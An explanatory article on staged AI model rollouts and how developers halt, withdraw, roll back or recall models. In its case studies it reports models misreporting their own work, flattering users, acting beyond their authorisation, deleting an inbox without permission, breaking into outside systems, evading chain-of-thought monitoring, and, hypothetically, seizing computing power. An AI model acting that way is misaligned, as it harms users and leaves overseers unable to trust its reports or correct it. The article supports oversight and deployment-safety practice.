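# Staged AI Rollouts and the Ability to Withdraw a Model

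## What a staged rollout is and what it means to take a model back

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new AI model to a small group of people first and then to successively larger groups, deciding before each step whether to go ahead. Developers hope to find faults while the model still has few users. Companies release ordinary software updates in much the same way. People also use "staged rollout" or "staged release" for an older practice, in which a developer publishes successively larger models, each available to everyone from the start.

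The two practices differ most when something goes wrong. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can narrow access after widening it, but once it has published a model for download, it can only decline to publish the next one.

### Weights, served models and open-weight models

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, and training is a long process of adjusting these numbers when the model makes mistakes. The numbers are usually called weights (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone who has the file of weights and suitable hardware can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

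A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. A served model runs on the computers of its developer or a hosting company, and users reach it over a network through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. These users never hold the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The categories overlap a little, since hosting companies also serve open-weight models to customers who lack the hardware to run them. Such a host can switch off its own service, but it cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

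*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release methods into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and examines how much control each leaves the developer. A developer that hosts its model can revoke a user's access. Through an API, it can also track what users do and limit how many requests they send. Once people can download the model, the developer has trouble tracking misuse, and users can more easily remove safety controls such as content filters. Restricting who may download the model only partly solves these problems, because people pass the files on to others.

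### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which for practical purposes means the number of weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave the company's reasons for not publishing all four together. Larger models tended to write more reliably, and OpenAI worried that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. So it published the smallest model first and the others over the next nine months.

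| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models and a first tool for detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far and a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a new detection model |

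MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had at first withheld the full model, then revised this position in May to what it called a staged release.

OpenAI used the gaps between stages for research and worked with four institutions. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the model's text. OpenAI's staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear case of people sharing malicious code. This evidence was indirect because OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own machines. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that governments and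 sophisticated criminal groups could be operating undetected.

OpenAI used the research in its release decisions. In Cornell's surveys, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. It had written in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change that plan.

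OpenAI could have stopped the rollout in August, but it could not have taken back the models it released in February, May and August, because other people already had copies on their computers. Stopping would have given only limited protection, because by then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

### From larger models to wider access

The meaning of "staged release" has since changed. *Staged release*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, contrasts the GPT-2 sense with how people use the term for models available only through an API. For those models the term has no precise definition, but it roughly means releasing narrowly at first and using that period to find and fix problems. The developer might release a weaker version before the full one, start with few users, or offer the full model with some functions switched off, such as fine-tuning (further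 training on a customer's own examples).

The stages of a rollout can also be degrees of openness. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing research papers and the general design first, then opening an API or a test page, and releasing the weights last. Stability AI attempted a shorter form of this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, hosting the model before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer can reverse the early steps of such a plan but not the release of the weights, and because of the leak, Stability AI did not choose when that happened.

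A typical rollout plan for a served model gives more and more people access to the same model. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, has a feature that suggests code as the programmer types. Under its *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, GitLab first gives a new model to the team that builds the feature, whose members know the current models well enough to compare speed and correctness. All GitLab staff get it next, and their larger volume of requests shows whether the company needs more capacity and whether the suggestions need cleaning up before users see them. Customers get it last, preferably a percentage at a time, and GitLab can exempt those who can't switch on schedule.

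Governments can also impose stages, and can reduce access to a model after it becomes available. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, and described this as a step towards broader availability within weeks. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, also reported that Anthropic had taken two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive. Anthropic then reopened Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

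Outsiders do not always know which stages a model has gone through. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on what they disclose, and one of its 100 indicators is whether the developer discloses the stages of the model's release.

### What developers watch between stages

Staged rollouts are easiest to understand in ordinary software, where Google's engineers call the first small stage a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as "a partial and time-limited deployment of a change in a service", together with its evaluation. The system sends a small share of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one, and engineers compare the two.

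Suppose the new version fails on 20% of the requests it receives. Sending it 5% of the traffic instead of all of it reduces the share of all requests that fail because of it from 20% to 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. When the new version does much worse than the old one, Google advises pausing and rolling back, or calling in a person to investigate.

The comparison is only as reliable as its measurements. Google's engineers recommend perhaps a dozen at most, chosen for how well they indicate problems users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices. Processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting users. The stage also has to be large enough and last long enough to resemble normal use. A defect that appears only under heavy load will probably be missed if the test runs at a quiet hour.

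A chatbot is harder to monitor because a bad answer does not produce an error code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked ChatGPT updates at the time. OpenAI ran each candidate model on sets of test questions, had its own experts talk to it, and ran safety tests. It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

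In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's pre-release checks. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but test users seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and approval ratings are a poor way to detect flattery. The company eventually restored the earlier version.

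### Halt, withdrawal, rollback and recall

Suppose a company is replacing version 1 of its customer-service model with version 2. The company runs version 2 on its own computers and has released it to 5% of its users. It has also given a copy of the weights to a bank, which runs the model on its own machines. Then someone notices that version 2 invents refund rules. The company can respond in several ways, each with a different effect.

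- A halt means not going on to the next stage. Version 2 stays at 5%. Those users go on reading invented refund rules, and so do the bank's customers.
- A withdrawal ends the use of a model that is already in use, by any means. The company can switch version 2 off for the 5%, but the withdrawal is incomplete while the bank's copy keeps running.
- A rollback is a withdrawal that puts an earlier version back in the model's place. The 5% get version 1 again instead of an error page.
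- A recall gets back or disables copies that are already in other people's hands. Here that means the bank deleting its copy, or the company disabling it remotely if it built in a way to do so.

Halting a rollout is different from withdrawing a model, though people inside the company can easily confuse them because both feel like pulling the model. On Google Play, the store for Android apps, for example, a developer can send an update to a random percentage of users and halt the rollout if something is wrong. According to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, no additional users then receive the new version, but those who already have it keep it. The developer has to send out another release to fix their copies.

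Rollback requires an earlier version that still works. A company whose first model is faulty has no such version, so it can only switch the model off or repair it. The Australian Government's *Statement 36*, guidance for public agencies that build AI systems, recommends an automatic return to the last stable version after a predefined critical failure. For other failures, it recommends that a person decide what to do.

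### The narrower terms in EU law

The European Union's AI Act also uses the words "withdrawal" and "recall", but in narrower senses. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, withdrawal is any step meant "to prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available" for distribution or use. This is closer to a halt, because it stops further supply without affecting existing users. Recall is any step meant to get a system back from deployers who already have it, or to end their use of it by "taking out of service or disabling" it. A company that switched off a faulty chatbot for its business customers would therefore be recalling it under the Act, even though the customers never held a copy.

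The Act's "deployers" are people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist's copy falls outside the definition of recall. Both definitions also depend on what a measure aims to do, so a recall that leaves half the copies running still counts as a recall. Later amendments, which appear in the current text of *Article 3*, added definitions of small and mid-sized companies but did not change these two. The everyday senses of the words are better suited to asking whether people have actually stopped using a model.

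### What might need taking back

The damage a faulty model can do depends partly on its exposure, which is the number of people or systems it reaches multiplied by how long it reaches them. If version 2 of the customer-service model reaches 50,000 people for two days, its exposure is 100,000 person-days. If it reached a million people over the same period, its exposure would be two million person-days. A small first stage and a quick withdrawal both reduce exposure, by limiting how many people the model reaches and for how long.

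Response time is the time from first exposure to the end of use, and it has three parts: detection, decision and execution. Say version 2 goes live on Monday, staff notice the problem with the refund rules on Wednesday, managers decide on Thursday to withdraw it, and engineers finish withdrawing it on Friday. The response time is four days, including two for detection.

The residue is what remains after a model is withdrawn. It includes copies of the weights, as well as derivatives, which are models made from the original by fine-tuning it, merging its weights with another model's, compressing it, or training a new model on its outputs. Training on outputs, a form of distillation, does not require the original's weights, and Bengio and colleagues note that it can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models. The residue also includes the outputs themselves, such as refund letters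 in customers' inboxes, and the harm to anyone who relied on them.

A staged rollout can give early warning of a fault, but a warning helps less if nobody can act on it. The claim to test is therefore that a staged rollout protects people only if the developer can withdraw a faulty model. A developer might need to take back five things: models it serves, released weights, derivatives, stored outputs, and harms already done.

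## Does a staged rollout protect if the model cannot be withdrawn?

The case for pairing a staged rollout with withdrawal rests on five premises:

1. The early stages expose few people.
2. If the model has a fault, the fault shows during those stages.
3. Someone notices the fault.
4. The developer can withdraw the model.
5. The withdrawal comes before most of the harm.

When all five conditions are true, a staged rollout clearly protects people. The developer may not need to be able to withdraw the model, because it could instead let the first users keep it and stop adding new ones. But neither response helps if the developer hasn't found the fault, so it makes sense to start with what early stages can reveal.

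### How small the early stages are, and what they reveal

Developers do not always begin with a limited release. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But in November it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its API on the same day, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

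A small group also does not guarantee low exposure if the stage lasts a long time. The number of users also leaves out everyone else a model can affect. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software and websites, because an agent with a single user can reach thousands of other people's computers.

Whether a fault shows up in an early stage depends first on how rare it is. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, and conversations are independent, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That chance is about 10% for 1,000 conversations and reaches 80% at about 16,000.

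Developers of large models can test on that scale before involving any customers. OpenAI simulated the deployment of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. By the same formula, 54,000 tasks give only a 42% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, though such a fault would turn up every day with millions of users.

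More conversations do not help to reveal a fault if the early users never create the conditions that trigger it. A developer's own staff are unlikely to try to defraud anyone with the model, and a company's trusted partners probably won't ask it for advice in a mental health crisis. The model may also behave differently in a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for these models, which is OpenAI's report on its safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave with customers. A first stage with real users doing real work is less open to this problem than a laboratory test, which is a good reason to include such a stage.

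Someone also has to notice a problem, and users' ratings can be misleading, as they were with GPT-4o. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated monitoring of everything the model did, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. OpenAI also required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. But the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that it was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value in the cases that matter, though he grants that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

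Withdrawal is realistic mainly for served models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The timing of a withdrawal matters, but so does the way the harm builds up. A chatbot that gives slightly bad financial advice does a little more damage each day, so withdrawing it after a week prevents most of the harm it would have done in a year. An agent can do all its damage to a user at once. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, mentions an AI agent that deleted a Meta researcher's entire inbox without permission. Withdrawing that agent the next morning would have protected other people's inboxes but would have been too late to save hers.

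### Halting protects the people who come later

The main objection to the claim that staged rollouts need withdrawal is that a developer can protect later users without withdrawing the model from earlier ones. Suppose the company with the faulty customer-service model has a million users and has given version 2 to 50,000 of them. If it halts the rollout there, the 50,000 may be stuck with the faulty version, but the other 950,000 will never read the refund rules it invents.

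In a recent case, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI meant it to power ChatGPT and Codex and to handle harder tasks with less human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says that the Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September and that OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

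GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to external tools and services when that might be unsafe. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Journal that reducing laziness is in tension with keeping a model within its authorisation. A model that keeps going when a task gets difficult is more useful, but it is also more likely to go beyond what the user authorised. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

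OpenAI stopped before the release, so it had nothing to withdraw from customers. Customers kept the models they already had, and the company focused on making the next ones safer. It did not drop the whole 6.1 series, since its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, reports safety results for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

The timing mattered too, because customers might have had trouble spotting these faults. Someone who asks an agent to run a set of tests and reads that it ran them will often believe it. A developer that relied on complaints from its first customers could have waited a long time to learn that its model misreported its own work.

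So a developer can protect people by stopping, with no withdrawal at all. The claim in its strict form is false.

### When halting is not enough

Halting a rollout works only under two conditions. The model and its effects must stay within the group the developer chose for the first stage, and even the worst-case harm within that group must be something the developer could accept.

Testing inside a company can fail both conditions. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to Australia's Medicare portal, and in July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the July attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model. The public never had access to it, so OpenAI could have halted its rollout at any time, but deciding not to release it would not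 have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI had to withdraw the model from use inside the company.

OpenAI seems to have accepted that internal use counts as exposure. In August, it expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, after tests could not rule out that the upcoming GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under OpenAI's rules, a model's cyber capabilities are critical if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In explaining the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

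A leak of the weights can turn a limited first stage into a release to everyone, as happened with Stable Diffusion, whatever the developer decides about later stages.

If a model cannot be withdrawn, halting the rollout after a contained first stage limits the number of people harmed but not how much each of them loses. If the 50,000 users of the customer-service model lose an average of 10 cents a day because it invents refund rules, together they lose $5,000 a day for as long as they have it. After a year, the total is about $1.8 million.

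### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much each of these conditions matters. Suppose a new model has a serious flaw with probability 0.1. Releasing a sound model to everyone produces 10 units of benefit, and releasing a flawed one to everyone does 200 units of harm. If the model is flawed, the first stage reveals the flaw 80% of the time. If the first stage reveals nothing, the developer releases the model to everyone.

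The expected value is the average result over many such releases. Sound models contribute 0.9 × 10 = 9 under every plan, so the plans differ only in their losses from flawed models.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 9 − 0.1 × 200 | −11 |
| Contained first stage, costing 2 if the model is flawed | 9 − 0.1 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 200) | 4.84 |
| First stage that the developer cannot undo, costing 20 if flawed | 9 − 0.1 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200) | 3.4 |
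| First stage that spreads to everyone | 9 − 0.1 × 200 | −11 |
| Contained first stage, and a rollback costing 20 for flaws missed at first | 9 − 0.1 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20) | 8.44 |

Not releasing the model is worth 0, so a developer that cannot release in stages should withhold this model. Adding a first stage makes the release worth 3.4, even if the developer can only halt the rollout and the first users keep a flawed model. Being able to take the model back from those users adds another 1.44.

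The ability to roll back later is worth more, at 3.6, even though the developer needs it only when the first stage has missed a flaw. That happens in just 2% of releases, but the developer then loses 200 without a rollback and 20 with one. In this example, withdrawal is therefore mainly useful against flaws that the early stages miss. A halt can't help with those, because nobody discovers them until the model has reached every user.

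The less a developer trusts its first stage to reveal flaws, the more it needs to be able to withdraw the model. If the first stage revealed only 60% of flaws, the value of the plan with only a halt would fall from 3.4 to −0.2, and the developer would do better not to release. The value of the plan with a rollback would fall only from 8.44 to 8.08.

A developer could also skip the stages. If it released to everyone at once and could always roll back a flawed model with a loss of 20, the expected value would be 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, which is higher than that of a first stage with no rollback. But this assumes that the developer always finds the flaw and acts before the loss exceeds 20, even though the whole public is exposed from the first day. Real withdrawals may well be slower. If the rollback came so late that each flawed release caused a loss of 42 or more, a contained first stage without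 rollback would be the better plan.

If the developer can halt the rollout but not withdraw the model, the plan's value also depends on the harm done in the first stage. If a flawed first stage does harm c, the plan is worth 5 − 0.08c, so the developer should not start the rollout if c is above 62.5. At c = 200, the first stage does as much damage as a full release.

The example leaves out the value lost to delay and the chance that a false alarm stops a sound model, both of which make a staged rollout less attractive. With a contained first stage and no rollback, a staged rollout would still be better than releasing nothing until delay removed a little over half the value of a sound release.

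### The value of being able to wait

When the first stage spreads to everyone, the developer still finds out about 80% of flaws, as in the other plans, but it ends up exactly where it would have been with no stages. The information has no value because the developer has no decision left to change.

Economists worked out the general principle in 1974, in two papers on irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who must choose whether to preserve or develop a natural area. The planner does not yet know how much people will value the area, but will learn more later. The planner can preserve the area now and still develop it later, but cannot restore it after developing it. Preserving it therefore has a benefit beyond the enjoyment people get from it in the meantime, because the planner can still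 act on new information. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, and it exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He compared a planner who accounts for future learning with one who treats the average of each uncertain outcome as if it were certain. The second planner chooses the irreversible option too often, even when the averages are accurate, because averages leave out the chance to change course.

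The same reasoning applies to the worked example. A full release is worth more than nothing only if the chance of a flaw is below 10/210, or about 4.8%. At first the chance is 10%, so the developer shouldn't release the model fully. If nothing goes wrong in the first stage, the chance falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%, and the developer should go ahead with the full release. If the stage reveals a flaw, the developer should stop. The stage has value because the two results lead to different decisions and the developer can still make either one.

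In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely postponed the company's open-weight model a week before its planned launch. He wanted more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Nearly all the value of testing such a model comes before its release.

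Waiting also has drawbacks, and the option to hold a model back can lose its value, as it partly did for GPT-2 after other groups replicated the model.

A working rollback reduces the need to wait. If the developer can reverse a flawed release at a loss of 20, a full release is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is below about 33%, compared with 4.8% if it cannot. So a developer that can withdraw its models may reasonably release them sooner. But if it overestimates how well its rollback works, it may release models that it should have held back.

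### Setting the size of each stage

The worked example takes the first stage as given. In practice a developer has to decide how many people to include, and companies' guidelines for this are often informal. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposed a way to calculate the number from two figures that the developer sets in advance. The budget is the total harm the developer will tolerate over the whole rollout, and the risk tolerance, δ, is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding that budget. With δ = 0.05, the method aims to stay within the budget at least 95% of the time.

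Each stage is an A/B test with randomly chosen users. The harm from a stage is how much worse the users with the new version fared than they would have on the old one, added up over the group. Nobody can observe how those users would have fared on the old version, so the developer estimates it from the users who stayed on it.

The method then divides the overall risk tolerance, δ, among the stages. If T stages get equal shares, each has a tolerance of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). With ten stages and an overall tolerance of 5%, each stage is allowed about a 0.5% chance of exceeding the budget.

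Before each stage, the developer uses all the results so far to update its estimate of the new version's average effect and to work out how uncertain that estimate is. From these it calculates, for any group size, the probability that the total harm will exceed the budget. It picks the largest group that keeps this probability within the stage's tolerance, up to half of all users. If no group is small enough, it gives the new version to nobody. Li and colleagues showed that the developer can find the right size by solving a quadratic equation instead of running many simulations.

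A simplified case shows how the groups grow. Suppose the developer has a budget of 500 units of harm. It knows little at first, and its cautious estimate is that each user might suffer 5 units, so it can expose 100 people. Together they suffer only 50 units, which leaves a budget of 450. With better data, the cautious estimate falls to 1 unit per user, so the next group can have 450 people. If the first result had been bad, the next group would have been smaller or the rollout would have ended.

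Li and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of simulated rollout, running 5,000 of each with a tolerance of 5%. In four kinds, including one where extreme results were unusually common, only about 1.2% of rollouts went over budget. They also applied the method to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using real averages and simulated individual users. The company's data scientists had chosen their schedule without an explicit budget, but it roughly matched the one the method produces for a developer that saves most of its budget for the later stages.

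The method failed when the new version became worse at every stage. It uses past results to decide how large each group should be, so it exposed too many people to a version that was worse than those results suggested. This is a serious limitation for AI models, since later users may well use a model in ways that early users never tried. The method would fail in much the same way if a model were harmless in 50,000 ordinary conversations and then helped one criminal do enormous damage.

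Li and colleagues' mathematical guarantee also depends on the assumption that a stage causes no harm if nobody in it has the new version. This is reasonable for a change to a website, because the company can switch everyone back and end the harm. Stopping in their method therefore means withdrawing the new version. If a developer only halts the rollout, people who already have the faulty version keep using it, and the harm continues to grow after the calculation has ended.

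It might be possible to adapt the method by counting in advance all the harm each stage could ever cause, including harm after the rollout stops. The proof allows other definitions of harm, as long as an empty stage counts as zero. A developer could perhaps estimate this harm for a served model in a closed trial. For published weights, it would have to predict what strangers will do with the model for years, and any credible upper limit would probably use up the whole budget before anyone downloaded the model.

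Another assumption is that one user's results do not depend on who else has the new version. This is plausible when the change is to a button's colour, but much less plausible for a model that can write scam emails, because most of the victims will never have used the model.

### Lessons for the next model and a head start for defenders

Staging has two further benefits that do not depend on withdrawal. One is that a developer can use what it learns from one model to improve the next. For example, OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) that its testers discover and checks that later models resist them. It can do this even if the older model stays in use for years.

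However, the lessons do not always carry over. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But according to the system card that Mowshowitz discusses, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak, so it made them refuse risky requests more readily, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial fix.

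The other benefit is a head start for defenders. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is useful to both attackers and software maintainers. If the maintainers get it first, they can repair some of the weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. In the worked example, suppose this preparation lowers the harm of a flawed full release from 200 to 150. The value of a contained first stage with no rollback then rises from 4.84 to 5.84.

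GPT-6 Astra's first users had little more than a few days with the model before its general release, which is a short time to find and repair weaknesses. But OpenAI kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. Their rollout has in effect halted at an early stage, with no date for the next stage. Anthropic and Google have similar programmes, and Futurum Group observed that all three companies now hold back their most capable cyber models from general sale.

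The repairs defenders make during their head start last whatever happens to the model afterwards. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers will find fewer weaknesses than they would have on the first day. A head start can therefore help even if nobody can ever withdraw the model, provided that defenders use the time and the model doesn't leak before they finish.

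## Models served by their developer: how withdrawal works and what delays it

Shutting down a served model breaks whatever customers have built on it, so a developer with a sound earlier version will usually want to switch back to it instead.

### A rollback step by step

Suppose the company with the faulty customer-service model wants to restore version 1. It needs more than the old weights. Engineers write standing instructions for a particular version, adjust its filters and connect it to tools such as the refund system, and they may have changed all of these for version 2. If version 1 cannot process the refund system's new forms, restoring it will introduce a new fault. The company therefore has to keep the old weights, instructions, filters and connections together, and test them from time to time.

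The engineers then redirect traffic to version 1 by changing the settings of the router, the program that decides which machine answers each request. This is usually quick, but routers can fail too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the program that chose between its variants sent some prompts to the wrong one, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

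A rollback also requires enough machines to run version 1. When version 2 has 5% of the traffic, version 1 is still handling the other 95%, so taking back the rest adds only about 5% to its load. When version 2 has 95% of the traffic, taking it back increases version 1's load twentyfold. A rollback is therefore easiest early in a rollout.

Once the rollout is complete, the company will probably have given version 1's machines to version 2. Suppose version 2 is more efficient, so a machine can answer 150 requests a second with it but only 100 with version 1. At 15,000 requests a second, version 2 needs 100 machines. If the company goes back to version 1, those machines can answer only 10,000 requests a second, so it has to find another 50 or turn away a third of the requests.

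Withdrawing a model is harder when it is partway through a task. A chatbot can finish one answer on version 2 and give the next on version 1, but an agent may have cancelled a customer's old order without yet placing the new one. The engineers can let running tasks finish, which keeps the faulty model running, or stop them and have someone repair the half-finished ones. Version 1 may be unable to take over if it lacks a tool the task needs or cannot handle as much text at once.

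Cutting off an agent's model doesn't stop programs the agent has already started on other computers, or cancel passwords it has received. OpenAI's internal system for stopping research jobs takes up to 35 seconds and works by refusing a job's next request to the model, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Engineers have to deal separately with anything the model's earlier answers started.

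The company still has to check that the withdrawal worked. If it records which version answered each request, it can quickly spot a data centre still serving the withdrawn model. Confirming that the fault has gone takes longer. If the fault used to occur once in 10,000 conversations, the company needs about 30,000 conversations without a recurrence to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen.

### Measures short of withdrawal

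A developer can often reduce harm from a model without replacing it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted the measures for doing this into five types. They wrote for developers that control access to their models, and regarded most of these measures as unenforceable for open-weight models.

| Type of measure | Examples | Applied to the customer-service model |
|---|---|---|
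| Restrict users | Block some accounts, or admit only approved ones | Block people who exploit the invented refund rules |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Slow the flow of wrong answers |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, switch off fine-tuning | Block every answer about refunds |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes uses, remove tools or web access | Disconnect the model from the refund system |
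| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, cut the power, delete it | End all use of version 2 |

A developer can also change the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, for example by telling the model never to discuss refunds. This needs no retraining, but the model may not always follow the instructions. OpenAI tried new instructions on the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025 before rolling the model back.

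Milder measures disrupt customers less, so a developer can justify them on weaker evidence and use them sooner. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown. But most mild measures work only if the developer understands the fault. For example, if a developer blocks answers about refunds without realizing that the model also invents delivery dates, customers will still get false dates.

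In one hypothetical case, a company lets users send more prompts per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an agent for long periods. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services. This removes the speed that the campaign depended on but leaves the model available for most other purposes.

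In another case, the milder measures fail. Attackers use a leaked model from one company to find ways past the filters on a second company's served model, which starts giving out dangerous biological information. The second company can't repair the filters fast enough. It considers limiting access to approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes access for everyone.

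Emergency shutdowns are common where a failure can quickly become a disaster, as in nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts. Shutting down an AI model is more likely to break customers' software than a targeted restriction is, and in some industries that could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within days of release, before other businesses had come to rely on them. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products use.

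### Who may press the button

A shutdown may also have to wait for someone with the authority to order it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that one night a model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power for its own task. Users mark many of the answers as unsatisfactory, and an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone is hacking the service, but it doesn't yet know that the model is responsible. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the team's leader shuts the model down without them because the company's response plan allows it.

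Toyota gave a similar power to its factory workers, any of whom could pull a cord to stop the production line. Spreading the authority this way makes a needed shutdown less likely to wait for one person, but also makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely. Automatic triggers involve the same trade-off. If they are too sensitive, they either interrupt the service for no reason or produce so many false alarms that staff stop taking them seriously.

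Outsiders cannot easily tell how quickly a developer would act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes a response plan for safety incidents. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff assess each incident's severity, and response teams investigate and contain it. The framework's section on incidents sets deadlines only by reference to legal reporting duties and does not commit OpenAI to withdrawing a model within a given time.

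OpenAI commits in the framework to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. Those conditions would make good triggers for withdrawal, but the framework does not turn them into rules a customer could plan around, such as "if this safeguard fails, we switch to the previous model within an hour".

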